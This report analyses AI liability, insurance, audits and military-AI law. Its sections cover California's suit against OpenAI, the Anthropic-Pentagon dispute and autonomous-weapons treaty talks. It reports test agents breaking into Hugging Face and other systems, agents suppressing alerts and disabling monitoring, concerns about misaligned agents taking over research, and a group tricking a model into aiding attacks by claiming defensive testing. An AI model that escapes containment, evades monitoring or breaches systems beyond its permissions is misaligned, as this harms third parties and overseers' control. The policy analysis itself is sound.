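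Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse with AI. A company hit by a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model. Experts agree on broad ideas such as testing and audits but not on which measures reduce the risk most. Since many businesses depend on the same few models, one failure could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers can normally pay for one customer's losses with the other customers' premiums, but that doesn't work if all of them have large losses at the same time.

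They make an exception for harms such as driverless car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to provide good data. For less visible harms, they fear that insurers would help companies avoid lawsuits without making their systems safer. They therefore think California was wise to choose reporting in SB 53. The reports could eventually give insurers the figures they lack, which may make liability work better.

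### The insurers' own case, and their exclusions

Some companies that sell AI insurance are more optimistic, and they have a commercial interest in being so. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, certifies and insures AI agents. Its founders argue that insurers will demand good standards and honest audits because they lose money when a customer's system fails.

Insurance has worked this way before. In the nineteenth century, when boilers often exploded, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the ones it insured. American car insurers pay for an institute that crash-tests new cars, and carmakers have redesigned models that did badly. Both cases meet Schwarcz and Wolff's conditions, because engineers could inspect a boiler or crash a car, and there were enough accidents to show which designs were safer. An AI insurer could learn in a similar way about small, frequent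 losses, such as those from AI customer-service agents that promise refunds the company never approved. It can't learn much about catastrophes from claims, because catastrophic claims would be very rare.

Other insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

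A large company whose policy excludes a harm has to pay for that harm itself, so it has more reason to be careful. A small one may go bankrupt and leave its victims with little. If a state required AI companies to carry insurance and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban. Weil wants insurance requirements based on the most harm each system is likely to cause, but he notes that regulators would need much better ways of estimating that harm.

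### The nuclear industry's shared fund

Insurers were also unwilling to cover the whole risk of nuclear power. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry has to pay for an accident but makes it easier for victims to get compensation. Today the operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to about $166 million for each reactor. There are more than 90 reactors, so the total comes to roughly $16 billion, less than a tenth of what the Fukushima accident in Japan cost. Congress has promised to consider further help if the total isn't enough.

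A similar fund for AI would have two advantages. Nuclear operators pay the second layer only after an accident, so the industry doesn't have to set aside $16 billion or find an insurer willing to cover it. Each operator also has a reason to worry about the others' safety. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the operators set up an institute that inspects all of their plants.

But such a fund does less to prevent harm. If six AI developers each promised $10 billion and one carelessly caused a $60 billion disaster, that developer would pay only a sixth of the cost. Nuclear operators split the cost across more than 90 reactors, so a careless operator pays an even smaller share, and the United States relies on licences and government inspectors to keep plants safe. AI developers have no equivalent regulator. They are also direct competitors, so they would be more reluctant than electricity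 companies to let each other inspect their most important technology.

Weil rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI because a cap on liability makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody can write a set of rules that would make frontier AI safe. He also blames capped liability combined with detailed regulation for almost entirely stifling nuclear power. But he objects to the cap, and legislators could leave it out. Developers could contribute to a shared fund and still be liable up to the full value of their assets if they cause a disaster. Contributions could also depend on each developer's safety record, though insurers currently lack the measurements this would require.

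### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

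The immediate damage was small for an attack of this size. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The case is therefore a good example of what Weil calls a warning shot. If a court could award only compensation, OpenAI might pay very little for an event that could have been much worse.

Bonta's claims don't depend on the size of the damage. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes two legal theories. The first is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety, violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the complaint, the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only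 27.

The second theory is public nuisance, an old rule against interfering with rights that a whole community shares. A typical case is a factory that pollutes a town's air. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk, so a judge should order the company to remove the danger. Courts disagree about how far this rule extends. Paint companies paid $305 million to settle a nuisance case over lead paint in California homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a large nuisance judgment against an opioid maker. It objected to using nuisance law against companies that sell lawful products. That objection matters less here, since Bonta is complaining about how OpenAI ran its own tests. He still has to convince a court that a risk of future cyberattacks is similar enough to pollution to count as a public nuisance.

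Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalty could reach $400,000, which would hardly matter to OpenAI. If the court instead counted 100,000 people who had relied on misleading statements, the penalty could reach $500 million.

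A court order could matter more than damages. If a judge told OpenAI how to isolate and monitor its tests, the order would work like a technical standard, with penalties for disobeying it. But it would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would have to write it without a recognised standard to follow.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions. The company has also said it is isolating its tests better and restricting their internet access.

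These changes could persuade a judge that less danger remains. Pusateri's complaint about unequal treatment is a good argument for rules that apply to every developer, but a weak defence. American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless, so OpenAI can't excuse its safeguards just by showing that its competitors' were no better.

The lawsuit also illustrates Ramakrishnan's concern about investigation. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another developer might conclude that it is safer not to publish such research. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. If he wins on that point, developers will have a reason to give a full account whenever they publish anything about their incidents, though they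 could also publish nothing. A legal duty to report, like the one in SB 53, removes that option for the incidents it covers.

### Harm from a model that nobody has bought

In Xinhua's and Boone's accounts, Bonta doesn't accuse OpenAI of negligence. Hugging Face or its customers could bring a negligence claim, which would fit the facts better than product liability.

Product liability doesn't cover a model that a developer is only testing, even if it causes damage elsewhere, because nobody has sold or distributed it. Ramakrishnan cites the Hugging Face break-in as the first known case of an internally used model escaping from a frontier AI company and causing trouble outside it. He reports that many people inside and outside the industry expect some of the greatest future risks to come from internal use. One such risk, which he thinks it would be a grave mistake to dismiss, is that misaligned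 agents could take over the automated research that builds the next models.

Negligence covers careless conduct whether or not anyone has bought anything. It could apply if a developer tested dangerous agents without isolating them, or secured a model so poorly that an employee stole it and used it to kill people. Ramakrishnan compares the theft to a case in which the Florida Supreme Court held in 2008 that an organisation that keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

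Weil's strict liability proposal would face one fewer obstacle here than in a case about a model already on the market, because OpenAI was running these tests itself.

Hugging Face would still have trouble recovering its losses under ordinary negligence law, which mainly covers physical injury and property damage. A company that spends $3 million investigating a break-in has lost money, but nobody has been hurt and its computers may still work. Ramakrishnan proposes a duty of care for AI behaviour that would be a crime if a person did it. This could close the gap, since it would cover breaking into another company's computers. His malfunction doctrine would also let Hugging Face reach a jury without finding out exactly what OpenAI did wrong. If the agents had instead shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the family could sue for negligence under existing law, though it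 would have to prove that OpenAI's carelessness caused the death.

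## Military use and misuse: where all three instruments weaken

If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the family could at least sue the developer, but the families in Minab would have to sue a foreign state's armed forces. Armed forces are largely immune from lawsuits, are often exempt from AI laws, and keep most of their records secret.

Military AI can go wrong in three situations:

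- A state's own forces use AI unlawfully or carelessly, as some accounts of Minab suggest.
- A customer uses a model in ways its supplier has forbidden. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over whether a supplier may forbid anything the law allows.
- A hostile state or armed group misuses a commercial model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, after convincing the model that it was doing defensive testing.

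| | Standards | Audits | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state's own forces | Armed forces write their own rules | Secrecy keeps most outsiders away | Immunity blocks most lawsuits |
| A customer that breaks the supplier's terms | The contract may be the only rule | The supplier may be unable to see how a classified network uses its model | The supplier has usually suffered no loss it could claim |
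| A hostile user | The attacker ignores them, though the developer can follow them | An auditor can test the developer's safeguards but not the attacker | The attacker is hard to identify and harder to sue |

### Rules that armed forces write for themselves

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU legislators reasoned that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is a better framework for lethal force. If the triage company sold the same software to civilian hospitals and to an army, the Act would still cover it. A version built only for the army's field hospitals would be exempt, even if it missed heart attacks for the same reasons.

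The closest American equivalent to a technical standard is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It covers weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The department revised the directive in January 2023 but kept its core requirement that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and "appropriate" is as vague here as it is in the AI Act's rule on accuracy.

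The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets have changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This rule suits AI well, because a software update can change a weapon's behaviour without changing its appearance.

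Outsiders can't tell how well the reviews work. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed one. It may be that no weapon had met the criteria, or that some had received waivers, since the deputy defence secretary can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. Four years later, the department would not tell DefenseScoop which weapons it had reviewed. Congress has since required the department to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

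On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force. Senator Ruben Gallego worried that rushing the update could endanger Americans and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would stop adversaries from tricking autonomous weapons into hitting friendly forces or civilians.

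The department also wants more of these weapons soon. It plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to build unmanned forces rapidly, which should begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The department writes its own safety rule for these weapons, and its hurry to field them gives it a reason to keep that rule loose.

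Even a strict version of the directive might not have applied at Minab. Maven ranks targets, but if people make the final choice, it is probably not an autonomous weapon. CSIS would therefore treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. Reviews would then cover the step where, by some accounts, the error occurred. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* proposes a smaller update to the existing definitions.

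### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review every new weapon, means or method of warfare they develop or acquire. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Only a minority of the states that have ratified the protocol are known to carry out regular reviews, and none has to publish the results.

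Such a review works best for a weapon whose effects are much the same everywhere, such as a poison. The effects of an autonomous weapon depend heavily on where an army uses it. Suppose a drone recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones:

| Place | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Military vehicles it attacks | Civilian vehicles it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
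| Desert front line | 100 | 100 | 95 | 1 |
| City | 100 | 9,900 | 95 | 99 |

In the city, more than half of the vehicles the drone attacks are civilian, although its error rates are the same as in the desert. A reviewer could approve the drone for the desert only, but that would protect civilians only if commanders obeyed the limit. The error rates could also change with the next software update or if the enemy disguised its vehicles. And a review of a cruise missile can't prevent an officer from aiming it at a school because of an old map.

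### Who can inspect military AI

An independent auditor has to see the evidence, and the public has to learn enough of the result to act on it. Military secrecy makes both difficult, so people inside the government do most of the inspection of American military AI.

The Defense Department's own testers have the best access to the evidence. Since the 1980s, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has reported to the defence secretary and Congress on whether weapons work under realistic conditions. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that office's staff by about half.

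An inspector general can investigate what happens after a weapon enters service. The law lets the defence secretary stop such an investigation to protect national security, although Congress must then be told. President Trump dismissed the defence department's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

Congress is the most independent inspector, since it neither builds nor operates the weapons. Its committees can see classified evidence, summon officials and withhold money, and it has its own audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. But members of Congress can't hand a classified finding to a victim's lawyer. The Pentagon still hasn't published its inquiry into Minab, so the families know only what the press has reported about its findings.

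Suppliers can't easily fill the gap. Anthropic discovered the Chinese group because the attackers used its service, where it could examine their activity and close their accounts. A supplier may see nothing that happens on a classified military network. Outside audits are therefore more useful against hostile users than against careless armies. An auditor doesn't need to know any military secrets to check whether a commercial model refuses to help with an attack.

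### Why victims can rarely sue

Sovereign immunity means nobody can sue a state without its consent. The United States gave only partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act. The Act's foreign-country and combatant-activities exceptions are both obstacles to a suit by the Minab families. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the foreign-country exception covers any injury suffered abroad, so the families couldn't avoid that exception by showing that someone in the United States had chosen the target.

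The shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 shows how the combatant-activities exception works. The US cruiser *Vincennes* shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed that a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's computerised Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing. Relatives sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both. It held that the exception applies even when Congress hasn't declared war. It also held that the exception protects the companies, because under it nobody owes a duty of care to the people against whom the military directs force.

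That protection is weaker if a contractor did something the military never ordered or authorised. This was the issue in *Hencely v. Fluor*, which reached the Supreme Court after a suicide bomber working for a subcontractor wounded an American soldier at a base in Afghanistan.

Suppliers have another defence for dangerous designs. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned in 1983 after his aircraft crashed into the sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect under state law if:

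1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The court reasoned that the government would otherwise pay for such lawsuits through higher prices, and that juries would second-guess military decisions. The defence matters a great deal to American soldiers because, under a 1950 ruling, they generally can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service, so the supplier may be the only party left to sue.

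A commercial AI model doesn't fit the first condition well. The Pentagon can order a helicopter hatch of a certain size, but it doesn't specify how a general-purpose model should respond to every question. Some courts have refused to apply the defence to products the government buys off the shelf. The second condition is hard to apply for the same reason. The third condition rewards a developer for telling the Pentagon that its model is too unreliable for a certain use. But a developer that never tested for a danger has nothing to disclose, which is the problem with investigation that Ramakrishnan describes.

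A supplier of AI for combat could therefore lose the *Boyle* defence and still be protected under *Koohi*. In Shavell's formula, its chance of being held liable would be close to zero, so even a cheap precaution that prevented many deaths would save it almost nothing in damages.

Under international law, by contrast, a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and owes full reparation, whether an officer or a computer program picked the target. But it is hard to find a court that can hear the case. Iran took the *Vincennes* attack to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, about $250,000 per victim, without admitting liability. That court can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and in 2018 it announced that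 it was leaving a friendship treaty that had let Iran sue it there. Iran would therefore struggle to bring a case there over Minab.

Victims of a hostile state face similar barriers. A Maryland man alleged that Ethiopia's government had infected his computer with spyware and recorded his calls for months. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed his case because part of the wrong took place abroad. An AI-assisted attack would raise the same problem, and the victims would first have to prove which state was behind it.

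### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If laws, inspectors and courts can't restrain a military customer, the supplier might do so through its contract. Anthropic, which signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, later tried this by seeking assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that by then the department's policy required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

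After the talks failed early in 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws meant mainly for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with opposite results.

In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's decision, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

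On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

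### Who should set the limits?

The government's case rests on democracy and on military need. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Anthropic's managers. Eastman's central point in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026) is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. If 50 drones attack a ship at once, the crew has no time to approve each shot, and the captain can't let a supplier's terms, or an update it has just sent, determine whether the defences fire. If five suppliers each had their own restrictions, officers would also have to remember which rules applied to which program.

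Anthropic argues that a developer knows better than its customer where a model fails, and it considers today's models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. It also argues that surveillance law hasn't kept up with AI. American agencies can buy some records of people's movements without a warrant, and a model can combine millions of these into detailed profiles. "Any lawful use" is a weak limit if the department can rewrite its own directive and courts won't hear victims' claims. A company can also normally decline a sale, and the customer can buy elsewhere.

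The government has the better argument about who should have the final say, but that argument supports having Congress set the limits rather than the department that wants to use the weapons. It also justifies ending a contract more than restricting what other contractors may use, because a supplier that openly refuses certain work is easier to plan around than one that secretly sabotages its product.

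Even if Anthropic wins in court, contract terms will be a weak substitute for law. The Pentagon can buy from a company with fewer objections. If five companies could supply a good enough model and each had an even chance of insisting on a restriction, all five would insist only about 3% of the time. A supplier also can't enforce terms if it can't see when they are broken. If it keeps enough control over the model to enforce them, the September ruling allows the government to treat that control as a danger. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would clearly have applied at Minab, where people still appear to have made the final decision to strike.

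### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could bind every government that joined, whichever supplier it used. States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, including blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

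In 2023, states asked an expert group to draft the elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and in September 2026 over 70 supported it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group agreed on a set of elements that month. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, had just published its own proposals for a binding treaty (ICRC, 2026).

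Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed to negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027 (Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026)). The proposal failed, and on 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an agreement and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. By one campaign group's count, 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one (Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)).

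Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). His complaint is hard to rebut, because if the experts finish in 2028 and states then choose a binding protocol, they still have to adopt and ratify it, while the American command for autonomous warfare should be operating in 2027.

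Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could write their own treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would avoid the veto, but the United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties. The ban would also be harder to verify than a ban on mines, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner can switch between the two with an update.

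### Other ways to prevent military harm

Treaties already prohibit attacks on civilians and require armed forces to take feasible precautions, such as verifying their targets, whether or not they use AI. The Biological Weapons Convention likewise bans biological weapons, even those designed with the help of a commercial model. It also requires its members to prohibit them at home, but it has no inspectors to check compliance.

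Procurement rules are more promising for a state's own forces, because a legislature can refuse to pay for a weapon that doesn't meet them. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The provision will bind the defence department only if the final act includes it. Congress could also refuse to fund targeting software unless it shows the age of its intelligence and records what the officer saw. Unlike a supplier's terms, those conditions would apply to every company that wanted the contract.

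Criminal law can punish individuals where victims can't sue the state, but it rarely covers honest mistakes. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, because investigators concluded they hadn't known the building was a hospital. An officer charged with a war crime after trusting a computer's wrong recommendation would have a similar defence. But military law also punishes neglect of duty, whether or not the officer intended to kill civilians. If an order required officers to check the age of their intelligence before every strike, prosecutors could charge someone who skipped the check.

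Procurement rules largely don't affect hostile users, and prosecutors can seldom arrest hackers who work for a foreign government. Export controls can at least deny these users advanced chips and access to closed models before an attack. The US government showed in June how quickly it can apply such controls to a model. Export controls are much less useful once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

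## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Only the military case combines self-written rules, secret evidence and immunity from lawsuits, but each of the other six cases has at least one similar problem.

| Case | Who knew the risk? | Could victims detect the harm and sue? | Could the defendant pay? | Could anyone measure compliance? | What acted first? | What did it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
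| Hiring software | Mainly the vendor, which had its own bias tests | Few could detect it, but anyone who suspected it could sue | Probably | Selection rates by race and sex, yes; fairness, no | New York's audits and Mobley's lawsuit, both in 2023 | Few employers published audits; a judge let applicants sue a vendor |
| High-risk systems in the EU | Mainly the developer | Injured patients, often; victims of bias, rarely | Depends on the developer | Not yet, because most of the standards are missing | Liability, whose new rules start about a year before the AI Act's high-risk duties | Nothing yet |
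| Cars | The carmaker, though regulators got some data | Yes | Yes for ordinary crashes; no for a fleet-wide failure | Crash rates, yes; software design, no | California's permits for Cruise; lawsuits for Tesla | Cruise stopped driving; Tesla is appealing a $243 million verdict |
| Chatbots and self-harm | The company, from its chat records | Yes, if the family found the chats | OpenAI and Google, probably; Character.AI, no | Whether a protocol exists, yes; whether it works, no | Lawsuits | New safeguards, though other pressures contributed |
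| Audits of frontier models | Developers, in part | No catastrophe has happened yet | Not for a catastrophe | Whether a developer kept its promises, yes; whether a model is safe, no | Voluntary reviews, such as METR's | The public learned that the evidence for one safety claim was weak |
| The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Yes, but the law may not cover purely financial losses | Yes for this attack; no for a catastrophe | No, for lack of a recognised standard | California's lawsuit | Undecided; OpenAI tightened its tests before the state sued |
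| Military AI | Armed forces, and suppliers in part | Deaths, yes; AI's part in them, rarely; immunity blocks most lawsuits | Yes, but courts can rarely make a state pay | Outsiders can't | The Pentagon's own directive | Unknown, because the reviews are secret |

### Patterns and exceptions

In every case, the organisation behind the system knew more about its risks than the authorities did. In Shavell's framework, that is a reason to rely on liability, but victims need the same knowledge to win in court. Outsiders often know only what developers choose to disclose. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack: OpenAI's agents had also broken into a non-public Australian government portal and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during testing.

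Car crashes are an exception because police, insurers and independent researchers can all collect evidence. Frontier models are a different kind of exception because even their developers, who know more about them than anyone else, can't reliably measure misalignment.

Lawsuits came first where someone had died and the family could identify the company. The exceptions were Mobley, who sued without seeing how the software had treated him, and the families in Minab, who have no court to go to. Lawsuits were slow to work even when the evidence was good. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that the 2025 Florida verdict was the first by a US jury against a carmaker over an Autopilot crash.

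Inability to pay damages seemed to be mainly a problem with catastrophes until Character.AI went bankrupt. Even a few wrongful-death claims can exceed what such a company can pay.

Outsiders could measure mostly paperwork, such as a posted ratio, a published protocol or a developer's promises. Waymo's record is the main exception, because crashes are easy to count and the company knows how many miles its cars have driven.

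The fastest interventions came from officials with the power to stop a product, rather than from standards, audits or liability. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable three days after its release. Such officials don't have to wait for an agreed standard or prove damages, which lets them act quickly but also makes their power easy to misuse.

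### When breaking a rule proves negligence

In 1920 New York's highest court considered a night-time collision between a car and a buggy without lights. The law required lights, so the court held that driving without them was negligence in itself unless the driver had an excuse. Under this rule, called negligence per se, the victim doesn't have to prove what a careful person would have done. Some American states apply the rule in full, while others treat a violation only as evidence of negligence.

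The rule applies only if the victim belongs to the group that the law protects and suffers the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. In an English case from 1874, a shipowner ignored an order to keep sheep in pens, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. The sheep's owner sued and lost because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading. For the same reason, a family suing over a chatbot's part in a suicide probably couldn't rely on a violation of the Illinois audit law, which is about catastrophes.

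The violation must also have caused the harm. Parents whose son never got the reminders California requires would still have to show that the reminders would have made a difference.

California and Illinois require developers to follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves, so a developer that violates its own framework also violates the law. But if courts treated every such violation as negligence in itself, developers would have one more reason to promise little. Courts should treat the violation as evidence of negligence and compare the developer's testing with what other developers do.

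### Whether compliance should be a defence

In American law, regulatory approval gives makers of medical devices a nearly complete defence against lawsuits, but it gives drug makers a much weaker one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter blocked a lawsuit by a patient whose catheter had burst. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it upheld an award to a musician who had lost part of her arm after an injection, although the regulator had approved the drug's warning label.

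The choice affects whether companies do more than a standard requires. In the earlier example, a $2 million precaution reduced the risk of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%. Suppose a standard now requires that precaution, and a second one costing $500,000 would reduce the risk to 0.2%. The second precaution is worth buying because it prevents $800,000 of expected harm, more than it costs. The table assumes a negligence rule under which a company that takes both precautions owes nothing.

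| How courts treat compliance with the standard | Chance of being held liable after an accident | What the further precaution saves the company | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full defence | 0% | $0 | No |
| Strong evidence of care | 30% | $300,000 | No |
| Weak evidence of care | 70% | $700,000 | Yes |
| No defence | 100% | $1 million | Yes |

A full defence does give companies a stronger reason to meet the standard. A company that has taken neither precaution expects to pay $5 million. Meeting the standard saves it all of that if compliance is a full defence, but only $4 million if it is no defence. A full defence therefore makes most sense if the standard requires nearly everything worth doing. That may be true of a mature technology, but it wasn't true of driver assistance in 2019.

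A full defence also gives companies more reason to lobby for a weak standard, because the standard would then limit what both the regulator and a jury can demand of them.

A presumption of reasonable care is a compromise. The victim could overcome it by showing that the company knew, or should have known, of a danger that the standard missed. "Should have known" is essential because if only actual knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by not looking for dangers.

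### Audit reports in court

Like a developer's internal tests, an audit report can help either side in court. Suppose a vendor thinks there is a 20% chance that its hiring tool has wrongly rejected 1,000 people, each with a claim worth $20,000. Without an audit, only 2% of them would find out and win, and the vendor would pay $400,000. If their lawyers obtained a thorough report, half might win, and it would pay $10 million. Before the audit, the vendor therefore expects such a report to add about $1.9 million to its lawsuit payouts (20% of the $9.6 million difference). It can avoid much of that cost by choosing a narrower audit that doesn't test for age bias or covers only the tool's newest version.

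Companies can reduce this risk through privilege, the right to withhold certain evidence from a court. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Neither protection is supposed to hide the underlying facts. A plaintiff can still ask for a tool's scores and have an expert analyse them, although a judge may protect data that lawyers have selected, as in the Workday ruling.

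Privilege can also make published audits misleading. A company can test a tool through its lawyers and fix the problems they find before a public audit, which is good for applicants. But it can also use the private results to choose the data that will make the tool look best in that audit. An auditor should ask whether the company has tested the same tool before, even if the company refuses to reveal the results.

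A proposed privilege for self-critical analysis would let companies keep honest internal reviews out of court. A federal court in Washington, D.C., protected a hospital's reviews of a patient's care in this way in 1970, but most courts have since been reluctant to extend the privilege.

Congress created a narrower version for lenders in 1996. A lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination, for example by sending in people who pose as borrowers, can keep the results out of a discrimination suit. But if the test shows a violation probably occurred, the lender keeps this protection only if it takes appropriate corrective action. The protection doesn't cover ordinary loan files.

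A similar rule would suit hiring software better than a general privilege, because it rewards companies for fixing problems and leaves applicants' scores available as evidence. But it would still leave about 480 people in the example with nothing, although they would have won with the report. The protection should therefore apply only to voluntary tests that go beyond a compulsory audit, and companies should still have to publish that audit.

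### Higher damages for companies without an auditor

Ramakrishnan would make it expensive not to investigate. He suggests four changes that legislatures could consider:

- A developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or at least taken reasonable steps to do so.
- It would also pay extra if it had not employed competent, credibly independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk periodically.
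- After certain catastrophes, the officers and directors of a developer without such outsiders would have to compensate victims personally.
- After certain catastrophes, the company would pay extra, and its officers and directors could be personally liable, if it had not used a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the disaster.

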